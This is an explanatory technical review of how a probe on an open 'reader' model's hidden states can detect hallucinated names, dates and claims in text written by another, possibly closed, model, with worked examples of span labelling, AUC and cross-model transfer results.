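# Detecting hallucinations in a closed model's text from the hidden states of an open model that reads it

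## How one model can read another model's text for fabrications

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can invent a court case, give a wrong date or cite an article that nobody wrote, all in the same fluent style as its true statements. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One family of detectors looks for them in the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A small classifier, called a probe, learns from labelled examples to use patterns in those numbers to distinguish fabricated statements from supported ones.

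Developers of closed commercial models don't give outsiders access to those numbers. However, an outsider can run the text through a second model whose workings are public and attach the probe there. The model that produced the text is the writer, and the second model is the reader. Papers also call the reader an observer, a surrogate, a proxy analyzer or a verifier.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

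Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Most models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes, this method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Models with different vocabularies can therefore split the same sentence in different places.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers, often thirty or more. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

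h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

where a and f are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. The vector h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ. After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those probabilities. One run of a text through all the layers is a forward pass.

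In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The attention results for earlier tokens therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the model can store and reuse them (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

### What a closed model withholds

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define an open-weight model as one whose complete weights, tokenizer and architecture are available, with enough code to run it on any input. Anyone with the hardware can run a forward pass on such a model and save every hidden state. They define a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a procedure users cannot see, and returns text. The provider's servers compute the closed model's hidden states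 but do not return them.

Providers have also cut back the little numerical information they used to give. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial services now expose only one logit, the raw score behind a probability, for each token the model produces. By comparison, a probe on an open model has thousands of numbers per token.

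Using a separate model as the detector can make sense even when the writing model's weights are available. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, mention products that send requests to several models, each of which would otherwise need its own detector, and writing models so large that running them again for detection would double the computing bill.

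### Self-reading and cross-reading

Suppose the writer is an open model with weights θ. Let c be everything in its context before the answer, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the tokens of its answer. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden state of answer token i at a given layer depends only on θ, c and t₁ to tᵢ. Self-reading, which means running the same context and answer through the same model again, therefore reproduces the hidden states the model computed while writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Therefore I am. I Think* to study how reasoning models choose actions. They let the models write first, then ran one full pass over the prompt and output and extracted the hidden states they wanted.

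The recovery is exact except for rounding error, which depends on such things as how many texts the hardware processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and compared their classifications under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. On identical prompts, 0.076% of classifications changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 did. Changes were much more common when the models generated new text, because a rounding difference could change which token a model chose and therefore the rest of its answer. Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of classifications changed. A detector that reads finished text avoids this problem because the text is fixed.

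The tokens must also match, and identical text does not guarantee that they do. A model can produce " cat" as one token or as " c" followed by "at", and *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) deals with models that generate such non-standard splits. If someone saves only the text and retokenizes it in the standard way, the writer may receive a slightly different token sequence from the one it generated. Saving the original tokens solves this for an open writer.

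In cross-reading, the reader has different weights and a different tokenizer from the writer, and it receives only the context the user can supply. Its hidden states may even have a different length. The reader computes a different function of the text, so the differences between its states and the writer's are not due to rounding. It also cannot recover information in the writer's states that did not affect the text.

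The knowledge gap between a writer model and a reader model consists of the facts that the writer has learned and the reader has not. For example, an obscure but real chemist's name may have appeared many times in the writer's training data, while an invented name never did, so the two names can leave different patterns in the writer's hidden states. A smaller reader trained on neither name has no such basis for telling them apart, so it may flag both as fabricated or pass both.

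Cross-reading also loses the writer's uncertainty. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example of a model completing a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do with interest rates, with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is about 0.90, against 0 for a model that is certain. The finished sentence shows only the word "raise". A reader can compute its own probabilities at the same point, but these measure the reader's uncertainty about the text, and Pesaranghader and Li warn of bias where the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture. Some of the writer's uncertainty may survive in wording that the reader can see, such as a hedge or a vague date. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) went further,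 concluding that a probe on the writer has features that a second model cannot directly and efficiently obtain from the input and output alone.

The reader also never receives some of the context behind the answer. A commercial assistant may add a hidden system prompt to the user's question, search the web, reason at length before it answers and filter the result. Michaelov and colleagues list all of these as possible parts of a closed system. If the assistant has just looked up this morning's exchange rate, for example, the figure in its answer is well supported, but a reader that sees only the question and the answer has no access to that support.

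### Factual and source hallucinations

How much these losses matter depends on what counts as a hallucination. A factual hallucination is a statement about the world that is false or invented. A source hallucination is a statement, true or false, that a supplied document contradicts or does not support. Source hallucinations matter most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to base its answer on.

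An answer can contain a factual hallucination without a source hallucination, or the reverse. If a document gives the wrong founding year for a company and the answer repeats it, the answer contains only a factual hallucination. If the answer adds a correct founding year that the document never mentions, it contains only a source hallucination. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) present a detector that compares an answer with retrieved documents. They accept that it will flag correct information missing from those documents in uses such as customer support, where answers should rest on approved documents alone. They note that in an open-ended assistant, this could mean treating useful information as groundless.

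To detect a factual hallucination, the reader needs the relevant knowledge in its own weights, so the knowledge gap applies in full. It can detect a source hallucination mainly by comparing the claim with the evidence, because both are in its context. Singh and colleagues base their method on this. They treat hallucination as a poor fit between an answer and its source, and expect any transformer (the type of network behind these models) to show altered attention when it processes a sentence that contradicts the source, whichever model wrote the sentence.

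Giving the reader the source document narrows the knowledge gap but does not close it, because comparing the answer with the document can also require knowledge. For example, the reader may need to know that Lima is the capital of Peru if the document mentions "the capital of Peru" and the answer has "Lima". When a closed assistant answers from web pages that it does not pass on, an outside reader has to rely on its own knowledge.

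### The reading procedure

Suppose a writer model answers a question about Marie Curie with two sentences: "Marie Curie left Warsaw in 1891. Étienne Valcourt joined her laboratory in 1909." The first sentence is correct, but the model invented Valcourt and the year he joined.

The user joins the prompt, the answer and any source document into one text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) puts the retrieved passages first, then the question, then the marker "Response:" and the answer. The probe must be trained and used with the same format, because every word before the answer can affect the hidden states of the answer's tokens.

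The reader's tokenizer now splits this text into tokens, so the writer's tokenization, which the user of a closed model may not know, no longer matters. The join between prompt and answer needs some care. Rathmayr and colleagues tokenize the two parts separately and put a space before the answer, so that its first word is split as it was in the training data.

Training and testing also require labels on the reader's tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search mark names, dates, citations and similar items in each answer and check them. They counted an item as fabricated if the search did not support it or turned up too little information. Each label applies to a span, which is a run of consecutive tokens such as a name or date. They discarded any span they could not confidently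 locate in the original text.

To transfer a span's label to a new tokenizer, one records which characters the span and each token cover, then gives the label to every token that overlaps the span. The label on "1909" falls on one token if the reader's tokenizer keeps the number whole, and on four if it splits the number into digits. Some noise is unavoidable because a token at the edge may include a character from outside the span, and the span may be longer than the error. Obeso and colleagues observe that in "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

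The reader then runs one forward pass without generating any text. On an A100 data-centre chip, Rathmayr and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per answer for a reader with 3 billion parameters (weights) and 198 milliseconds for one with 14 billion.

The detector keeps the hidden states of the answer's tokens from one layer of this pass, and research groups choose different layers. Obeso and colleagues default to the layer at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer Llama model. Rathmayr and colleagues use the layer halfway up a Llama model of the same size and depth, after tests in which middle layers beat the last one. Furumai and colleagues use the final layer. These groups detect different things with different classifiers, so their choices don't show that they disagree about the best layer. Anyone with labelled data can test several layers.

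The probe turns each hidden state into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until fabricated tokens tend to score near 1 and other tokens near 0. In the simplest version, training leaves the reader model unchanged. If w·h + b is 1.45 for a token, the token's score is 0.81.

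A span's score is the highest score among its tokens. If the reader model splits "Étienne Valcourt" into four tokens that score 0.22, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.64, the span scores 0.81, whereas an average would give about 0.51. The maximum suits errors that show at only one token. The first token of a name often gives little evidence of an error, because its hidden state contains nothing about the tokens that follow. However, a long span is more likely than a short one to contain a stray high score.

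Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states over the whole answer and compute one score for it, instead of scoring each span. This removes the need to align labels, but a user who sees a high score has to find the faulty passage. A token-level detector can highlight the passage, but in ordinary use nobody has marked the spans in advance, so the detector has to flag runs of high-scoring tokens. Tests on spans that annotators have already marked do not measure how well it finds the spans' boundaries.

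### Measuring the result

Suppose the five spans in the Curie answer score as follows.

| Span | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Étienne Valcourt | fabricated | 0.81 |
| 1891 | supported | 0.55 |
| 1909 | fabricated | 0.40 |
| Warsaw | supported | 0.20 |
| Marie Curie | supported | 0.10 |

The usual measure is the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Pairing each of the two fabricated spans with each of the three supported spans gives six pairs. "Étienne Valcourt" scores higher than all three supported spans. The fabricated "1909" scores higher than "Warsaw" and "Marie Curie" but lower than "1891". Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

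A working detector also needs a threshold above which it flags an item. At 0.5 it catches "Étienne Valcourt", misses "1909" and wrongly flags "1891", so it catches half of the fabrications with a false positive rate (the share of supported items wrongly flagged) of one in three. At 0.3 it would catch both fabrications with the same single false alarm. At 0.6 it would catch only "Étienne Valcourt", with no false alarm. The AUC is 0.83 at every threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. For this reason, Obeso and colleagues also report the share of fabrications caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

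Even a 10% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 spans are fabricated, a detector that catches 70 of them at that rate will also flag 90 of the 900 supported spans, so more than half of its alarms are false. As fabrications become rarer, this share rises, while the AUC can stay the same.

### Three experiments that are easily confused

Papers report that detection "transfers across models", but their experiments change different things. The experiments are listed below, with A and B standing for two models.

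| Experiment | The probe trains on | The test uses |
|---|---|---|
| New writer, same reader | A's hidden states over A's text | A's hidden states over B's text |
| Training labels from another model's text | A's hidden states over B's text | A's hidden states over A's text |
| Trained probe moved to a new reader | A's hidden states | B's hidden states |

In one test, the probe stays on the model it was trained for, and that model reads text written by a different model. Only this test directly shows whether a probe can do what checking a closed model's text requires. Obeso and colleagues ran it with long answers from five open models.

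Checking every name and date in thousands of answers is expensive, so it helps to know whether one set of labelled text can be used to train probes on many reader models. Obeso and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one model's hidden states as it read text that another model had written. If such a probe works, developers can reuse old labels, but this does not show that it can detect fabrications by a model whose text was not in the training data.

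Rathmayr and colleagues did not test whether a trained probe works on a new reader, but they expect it to fail. The probe's w has one weight for each number in the old reader's hidden state. That length ranges from 2,048 to 5,120 among their readers, and w·h is undefined if the new reader's hidden state has a different length. Even if the lengths match, there is no reason to expect position 17 to mean the same thing in both models.

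A translation between the two spaces can rescue the probe. Suppose that a matrix M and a vector m, fitted on ordinary text without labels, predict the old reader's state from the new one's: h_old ≈ M·h_new + m. Putting this into the old probe gives

w·(M·h_new + m) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_new + constant

so Mᵀw serves as the probe for the new reader. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small models with linear maps. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did it between models of three families, with probes for true against false answers and for positive against negative reviews. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the new model's own probe. Where that probe reaches 0.80, the moved one would reach 0.74 to 0.77.

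That is a good result for a probe trained without labelled examples from the new reader, but cross-reading does not require probes to transfer between readers. Anyone who switches readers can run the existing labelled texts through the new one and train a new probe. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that extracting the new hidden states takes under an hour per model on an A100, plus a search for the right layer if the model is of an unfamiliar type.

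They also advise keeping the numerical precision the same, after accidental mismatches during development lowered their AUC by 0.02 to 0.16. Khatri, however, found that precision had almost no effect on probes for sentiment and spam. Detecting fabrication may be more sensitive to precision, or the mismatches may have been larger than any Khatri tried. Matching the precision is safer until someone settles this.

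### Three views of cross-reading

One view is that the signs of fabrication are in the text and how well it fits the facts or the source, so any competent reader model can detect them, whichever model wrote the text. A second view is that the writer's hidden states contain information about its own knowledge and uncertainty that never reaches the text, so a reader must do worse than a probe on the writer's hidden states. A third view is that the two models make different mistakes, so a reader can catch errors that leave no sign in the writer's hidden states.

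## The view that any competent reader can see the signs

If the signs of fabrication are in the text itself, a probe should work almost as well on another model's text as on the reader model's own. The main evidence for this view is a September 2025 test by Obeso and colleagues, in which each of five open models read long answers written by all five.

### Questions, models and labels

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-Small-24B from Mistral. The number before the B in each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

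The questions came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and LongFact++, a set ten times larger that the team wrote for the study. LongFact++ has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. It also has 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for research summaries with references, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. The team left out less famous cases because the models often refused to discuss them. Every prompt ended with an instruction to give as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible, which led the models to fabricate many details.

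The team kept 2,000 prompts for testing and gave them to all five models, and could therefore compare each reader on five sets of answers to the same questions.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, marked the spans and checked them on the web. Half of the spans had five tokens or fewer. The instructions required a span to be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery counted as an error. Claude was also instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to answer "insufficient information" when it could not confirm one. Spans with that answer were counted as fabricated.

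### Probes with low-rank adapters

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of detector. One was the linear probe, which uses the reader's hidden states unchanged. The other added low-rank adapters (LoRA) to the reader.

A low-rank adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix W, which stays fixed. The layer computes with W + BA in place of W, where B has a few columns and A has the same number of rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The team put adapters in all the layers before the probe and trained them together with the probe's own weights. The adapters change the hidden states so that fabricated tokens are easier for the probe to detect.

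Training minimised the following loss:

(1 − ω) · Σ cᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

Here CE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is small when the score p is close to the label y. The first sum runs over all tokens, and c gives tokens inside a marked span ten times the weight of other tokens. The second sum runs over spans and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts by learning from every token and ends by learning to give at least one token in each fabricated span a high score and every token in a supported span a low one.

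Adapters can make a model write worse, which is a problem if the same model must write and detect hallucinations at once. With the default settings, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of quality comparisons against the original model, where 50% would mean no change. This does not matter in cross-reading, because nobody uses the reader to write.

### How well the models read their own text

The results below are for self-reading on LongFact. Recall is the share of fabricated spans that the adapter probe detects at a false positive rate of 10%.

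| Model | AUC, linear probe | AUC, with adapters | Recall, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% |

The two Llama probes had an advantage because the team trained them on about 25,000 answers from all five models, but trained each of the other probes on 2,000 answers from that probe's own model.

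For the Llama models, Obeso and colleagues also tried three measures of the writer's uncertainty. Two use its next-token probabilities. The third, semantic entropy, takes ten alternative continuations from the writer and measures how much their meanings vary. None had an AUC above 0.76 on LongFact. The writer's uncertainty is one of the things an outside reader lacks, but in long answers it predicted hallucinations much less accurately than a probe did. This supports the view that a reader can detect hallucinations without access to the writer.

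On short trivia answers, however, the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. A detector without access to the writer's uncertainty could therefore lose more accuracy when the answer is a single name or date.

### What happened when the models read each other

For the cross-reading test, the team trained a new adapter probe for each of the five models, this time only on that model's own answers, and ran each probe on the test answers of all five. This gave 25 AUCs, five for self-reading, where a model reads its own answers, and twenty for cross-reading, where it reads another model's. Obeso and colleagues report that the cross-reading AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the self-reading ones. They conclude that the probes "mostly capture model-agnostic features of factuality, rather than model-specific signals".

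A loss of 0.02 to 0.04 from an AUC of 0.89 leaves 0.85 to 0.87, or about 90–95% of the advantage over guessing. The share of fabrications caught could fall by more than this suggests. Llama-3.1-8B's linear probe had an AUC 0.04 lower than its adapter probe's, and at a 10% false positive rate it caught 59% of fabrications instead of 68%. A cross-reader that loses 0.04 might lose about as much recall, although AUC does not determine recall exactly.

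A probe on another model can detect hallucinations better than a probe on the model that wrote the text. While checking their labels, the team ran both Llama probes on 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.910, and the probe on Llama-3.3-70B had 0.933. Llama-3.3-70B is almost nine times larger, and in the matrix too, the probes on larger models did better on every writer's text.

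The matrix alone cannot explain the typical loss, because each probe was trained only on its own model's answers. When a probe is tested on another model's answers, the reader is no longer the writer, and the text also comes from a writer the probe was not trained on. A user can make the text familiar by labelling some of the closed model's answers and training the probe on them, but has no way to get the closed model's hidden states.

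In a separate test, Obeso and colleagues trained one probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Mistral's own answers and another on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The two probes' AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. If Mistral's hidden states contained a strong sign that appeared only when Mistral was inventing something, the probe trained on Llama's answers would have had no examples of it and should have done clearly worse on Mistral's own text. The loss was very small, so either no such sign exists or it adds little to what a probe can learn from another model's fabrications. This is the best single argument for the view, but the team tested only one reader and one alternative source of training text.

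Here, "model-agnostic" describes the signs, not the numbers that represent them in each reader's hidden states. In a pilot study, *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on each of three models, which had about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same length, and applied them directly to the hidden states of the other two. The AUCs fell almost to chance, as Rathmayr and colleagues expected for a probe moved to a new reader. This result does not count against cross-reading, because cross-reading uses a probe only with the reader it was trained on.

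### Why fabrications might look alike to different readers

One possible reason is that developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the reading model has often learned the fact that the writing model gets wrong. If an answer gives 1893 as the year Marie Curie left Warsaw, a reading model that has learned the correct year, 1891, can find the mistake whichever model made it.

Shared ignorance could have the same effect. Models learn little about things that appear in only a few documents, and a writer pressed for detail about them tends to invent it. The reader doesn't know the true answer either, but recognizing that a name is unfamiliar may be enough. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in hidden states which mark whether a model knows a person or thing. When a reader processes "Étienne Valcourt", a probe could flag the name as unfamiliar. This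 works as long as most names unfamiliar to the reader are ones the writer invented. It goes wrong where the two models know different things, but that difference may be fairly small among models trained at about the same time on similar data.

The third candidate is a recognisable style of invention. A made-up reference may pair common surnames with a plausible journal and a tidy page range, and a made-up biography may give its subject the most typical career. *Shared Imagination* (2024) found that 13 models from four families, including the closed GPT and Claude families, agree to a surprising extent about purely imaginary content. This makes a common style at least plausible.

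The cross-reading matrix is evidence against the probe depending on the writer's private signals, which would have caused a large drop in performance away from the diagonal. The matrix can't distinguish among the other three explanations, because each predicts a small drop. Every probe did worse on text by larger writers, which looks like an effect of knowledge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that smaller readers cannot verify. However, larger models may also invent more convincingly, which would make a reader that relied on style do worse too.

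Edited text would give a better test. If someone replaces a real name in an answer with another real name of the same kind, the style stays the same and only knowledge can reveal the error. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* provides the closest existing evidence. It describes probes trained on errors that people edited into texts and on errors that models made themselves. Probes trained on the edited errors did poorly on the natural ones. Natural fabrications may therefore have signs that planted errors lack, such as a typical style or traces of the writer's uncertainty. But the probes also did poorly when moved from one task to another, so narrow training could explain the whole result. The experiments also concerned source hallucinations, not factual ones.

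A reader that succeeds mainly by noticing unfamiliar names could have a high AUC on names and still be poor at detecting false relationships between real things. For example, one span in the data of Obeso and colleagues gives a year for somebody's election to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy is real and the year is ordinary, so only someone who knows about that particular election can tell whether the statement is true. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are of this kind, and that their method catches them only when the labeller happens to mark a longer phrase. According to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), Han and colleagues (2025) instead trained linear probes on whole claims, which suits such errors better.

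### Similar writers and altered readers

The five writers are similar. All came out between mid-2024 and January 2025, two belong to the Llama family, and four have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. All five also answered prompts that called for detail. The experiment shows that probes transfer among models of this kind, but none of the text came from a closed model. A writer with much more factual knowledge than the reader, or one that leaves out details when its confidence is low, could produce fabrications that are harder to tell from its true statements.

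Every reader in the matrix had adapters trained to detect fabrications, so the matrix does not show that an unaltered model's hidden states transfer equally well. Those hidden states probably contain most of the necessary information, since linear probes without adapters had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.87 in self-reading. But training the adapters could have taught the readers patterns in the wording that the original models did not represent clearly.

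Mrykhin and Malykh came closer to an unaltered reader. Their method keeps all the reader's weights fixed and inserts a few trainable vectors alongside the input's token vectors, typically at the start. It trains these vectors together with a linear probe. The inserted vectors still influence the answer's hidden states, but the method trains far fewer numbers than adapters require. For a model with hidden states of length 4,096, ten inserted vectors contain 40,960 numbers.

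One test of cross-reading used short answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, with Qwen3 models of three sizes and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each detector was trained on its own model's answers and then tested on the other models' answers. Detection worked across models and across the two families, which supports the view. But each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. If one writer's errors were easier to find, all the detectors would have done best on that writer. The best result instead depended on the reader, so something about the match between reader and writer must help.

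Mrykhin and Malykh attribute this to patterns specific to each model. A detector may do better on its own model's answers because it reads the writer's hidden states, or just because it was trained on the same writer's text. Their experiment doesn't show which, because they always trained a detector on its own model's answers. The match was not the main influence on detection quality. For most writers, the detector built on the largest model did best, whether or not that model had written the answer.

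### What the labels measure

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person who looked up 50 spans agreed with 84% of the labels, though with so small a sample the true rate could reasonably be from about 71% to 92%. They also reworded 100 Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unchanged text. They warn that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to check than those in a typical model answer.

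Claude gave the right label to every span it marked that contained a planted error. It missed the other 175 errors because it never marked them as spans. The AUC covers only marked spans, so it leaves out these missed errors but includes true statements wrongly labeled "fabricated".

Suppose that Claude marks 300 spans, of which 100 are fabricated. At a 15.8% error rate, it also labels about 32 of the 200 true spans as fabricated. If these mistakes were random, even a detector that ranked every real fabrication above every true statement would have a measured AUC of only 0.88. The best probes matched or exceeded that. Perhaps more than a third of the marked spans were fabricated, which would raise the limit, or perhaps Claude made fewer mistakes on these answers. The probes may also have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes.

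That last possibility matters for the cross-reading result. Claude was instructed not to confirm very specific, obscure claims, so its mistakes were probably concentrated among them. A probe trained on its labels could learn to flag obscure details whether or not they were true. Any reader can recognise such details in any writer's text, and Claude labelled all five writers under the same instructions. The probe would then transfer well between writers and have a high AUC on each, partly because it flagged true statements that Claude had not confirmed.

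When the larger model Claude Opus 4 relabelled the 224 Llama answers, the AUCs rose by only about 0.01, which gives some reassurance that the probes are not fitted to the quirks of one labelling model. But both labellers come from the same company and may well be cautious about the same kinds of claims. A better check would be to run the probes on obscure statements that people had confirmed one by one, and count how many they flag.

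Random labelling mistakes would pull every AUC towards 0.5, making the differences between readers look smaller. In the example with 300 spans, a measured gap of 0.04 between self-reading and cross-reading would correspond to a true gap of about 0.05.

### New kinds of text and other detectors

Signs that work for several writers may still work only for certain kinds of questions, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Llama probes with adapters had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, even though their training data included no medical conversations. They also had AUCs of about 0.88 on mathematics problems, where there are no names or dates to flag. Linear probes trained only on long answers had AUCs within 0.05 of those trained on short answers when both were tested on trivia. But when tested on long answers, the probes trained on short ones had AUCs about 0.10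 lower than those trained on long ones.

Other researchers had less success. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that the probes released by Obeso and colleagues did little better than chance on other long-form datasets. The evaluation treated each whole answer as one span, which puts a detector built to find individual names at a disadvantage because long spans are more likely to contain stray high scores. Scoring whole answers worked on the mathematics problems, though, so this may not account for all of the failure. Mrykhin and Malykh trained Gemma 3 12B detectors on two of three collections, covering trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions, and tested them on the third. The AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.63 even though the same model wrote and read the answers. In their experiments, switching to a new type of question reduced performance far more than switching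 to a new writer.

Some detectors also get worse when the text comes from a new writer. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) took detectors trained on one model's answers and tested them on TriviaQA answers from models of other families and sizes. Two of them, HaloScope and TSV, often became noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to shifts in the reader's features when the writer changes. The paper proposes a rival method that works on the wording of answers, so the researchers had less reason to tune the older detectors. Even so, the result conflicts with a strong form of the view, that any probe on any competent reader will work. How the detector is trained, and on which model's text, also seems to matter.

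Two other projects on long answers do not test this view, because in each the model that read the answers had also written them. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B read its own LongFact answers. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, trained its probes on Gemma's own answers to LongFact++ prompts. Both projects used much the same questions as Obeso and colleagues, so repeating the cross-reading test with either project's probes would take fairly little work.

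## The view that the writer holds information the reader lacks

The small loss that Obeso and colleagues found in cross-reading could mean that the writer's hidden states contain evidence that is missing from its text. *Inside-Out* (2025) gives some support for this explanation, finding that models consistently encode more facts internally than they express in their outputs. In an extreme case, a model's internal scores identify the right answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated attempts. However, a second model may have learned the same fact, so the finding does not show that an outside reader would miss it. Testing that requires comparing the writer's own signals with an outside reader's.

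### Two results from 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3 still returned the probabilities of its five most likely tokens at each position, while ChatGPT returned only text. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested whether an open model's probabilities could be used when the writing model's were unavailable. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. They labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73% of them.

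They gave each sentence four scores: the average and the maximum of −log p over its tokens, and the average and the maximum of the entropy of the model's probabilities at each position. The value −log p is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that appears in the text. They computed the scores once with GPT-3's own probabilities and again with those of open models that read GPT-3's text.

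The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds. A random ranking gets 72.96 because most of the sentences are false.

| Sentence score | GPT-3 itself | LLaMA-30B | OPT-30B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average −log p | 83.21 | 75.43 | 67.70 | 69.00 |
| Highest −log p | 87.51 | 74.01 | 67.32 | 67.51 |
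| Average entropy | 80.73 | 80.80 | 77.13 | 77.40 |
| Highest entropy | 85.75 | 80.92 | 76.58 | 76.98 |

GPT-3's best score is 14.6 points above random, and LLaMA-30B's best is 8.0 points above. OPT and GPT-NeoX stay close to random, and their −log p scores fall below it. LLaMA matches GPT-3 only on average entropy, where GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because its entropy covered five tokens per position, while LLaMA's covered the whole vocabulary. The difference is larger for whole passages, where GPT-3's average −log p correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of how inaccurate each passage was, and LLaMA-30B's correlated at 0.22.

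Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in style between models. Another model can assign a low probability to an ordinary word in GPT-3's text because it would have worded the sentence differently. This weakens the result as evidence about hidden states, because a raw probability depends on both the wording and the fact, while a probe trained on labelled examples could learn to ignore the wording.

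They also estimated the writer's uncertainty without using its probabilities. They drew 20 more passages from GPT-3 on each subject and had ChatGPT judge whether these supported each original sentence. This method scored 93.42, better than GPT-3's own probabilities. It requires many more queries to the writer, so it does not help someone who has only one finished text.

Later that year, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, reported a result that seems to point the other way. They wanted confidence scores for answers by GPT-4, which returned no probabilities. In one method, GPT-4 wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. In the other, Llama 2 70B answered the same multiple-choice question without seeing GPT-4's answer, and the probability it assigned to its own choice was used as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.

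Llama 2's probabilities did better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 sets of questions, which covered subjects such as medicine, law and physics. The measure was GPT-4's accuracy on the answers with the highest confidence scores, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. It was 82.1% with Llama 2's probabilities, 80.5% with GPT-4's stated confidence and 73.5% with random scores. The paper calls this measure "AUC", but it differs from the AUC used for the probes above. On the probes' measure, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.657 and 0.650.

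The two papers are consistent because they compare the outsider with different things. Manakul and colleagues compared it with the writer's actual probabilities, and Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with the confidence the writer stated in its text. GPT-4's stated confidence was too crude to rank most of its answers, since it gave 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values in all.

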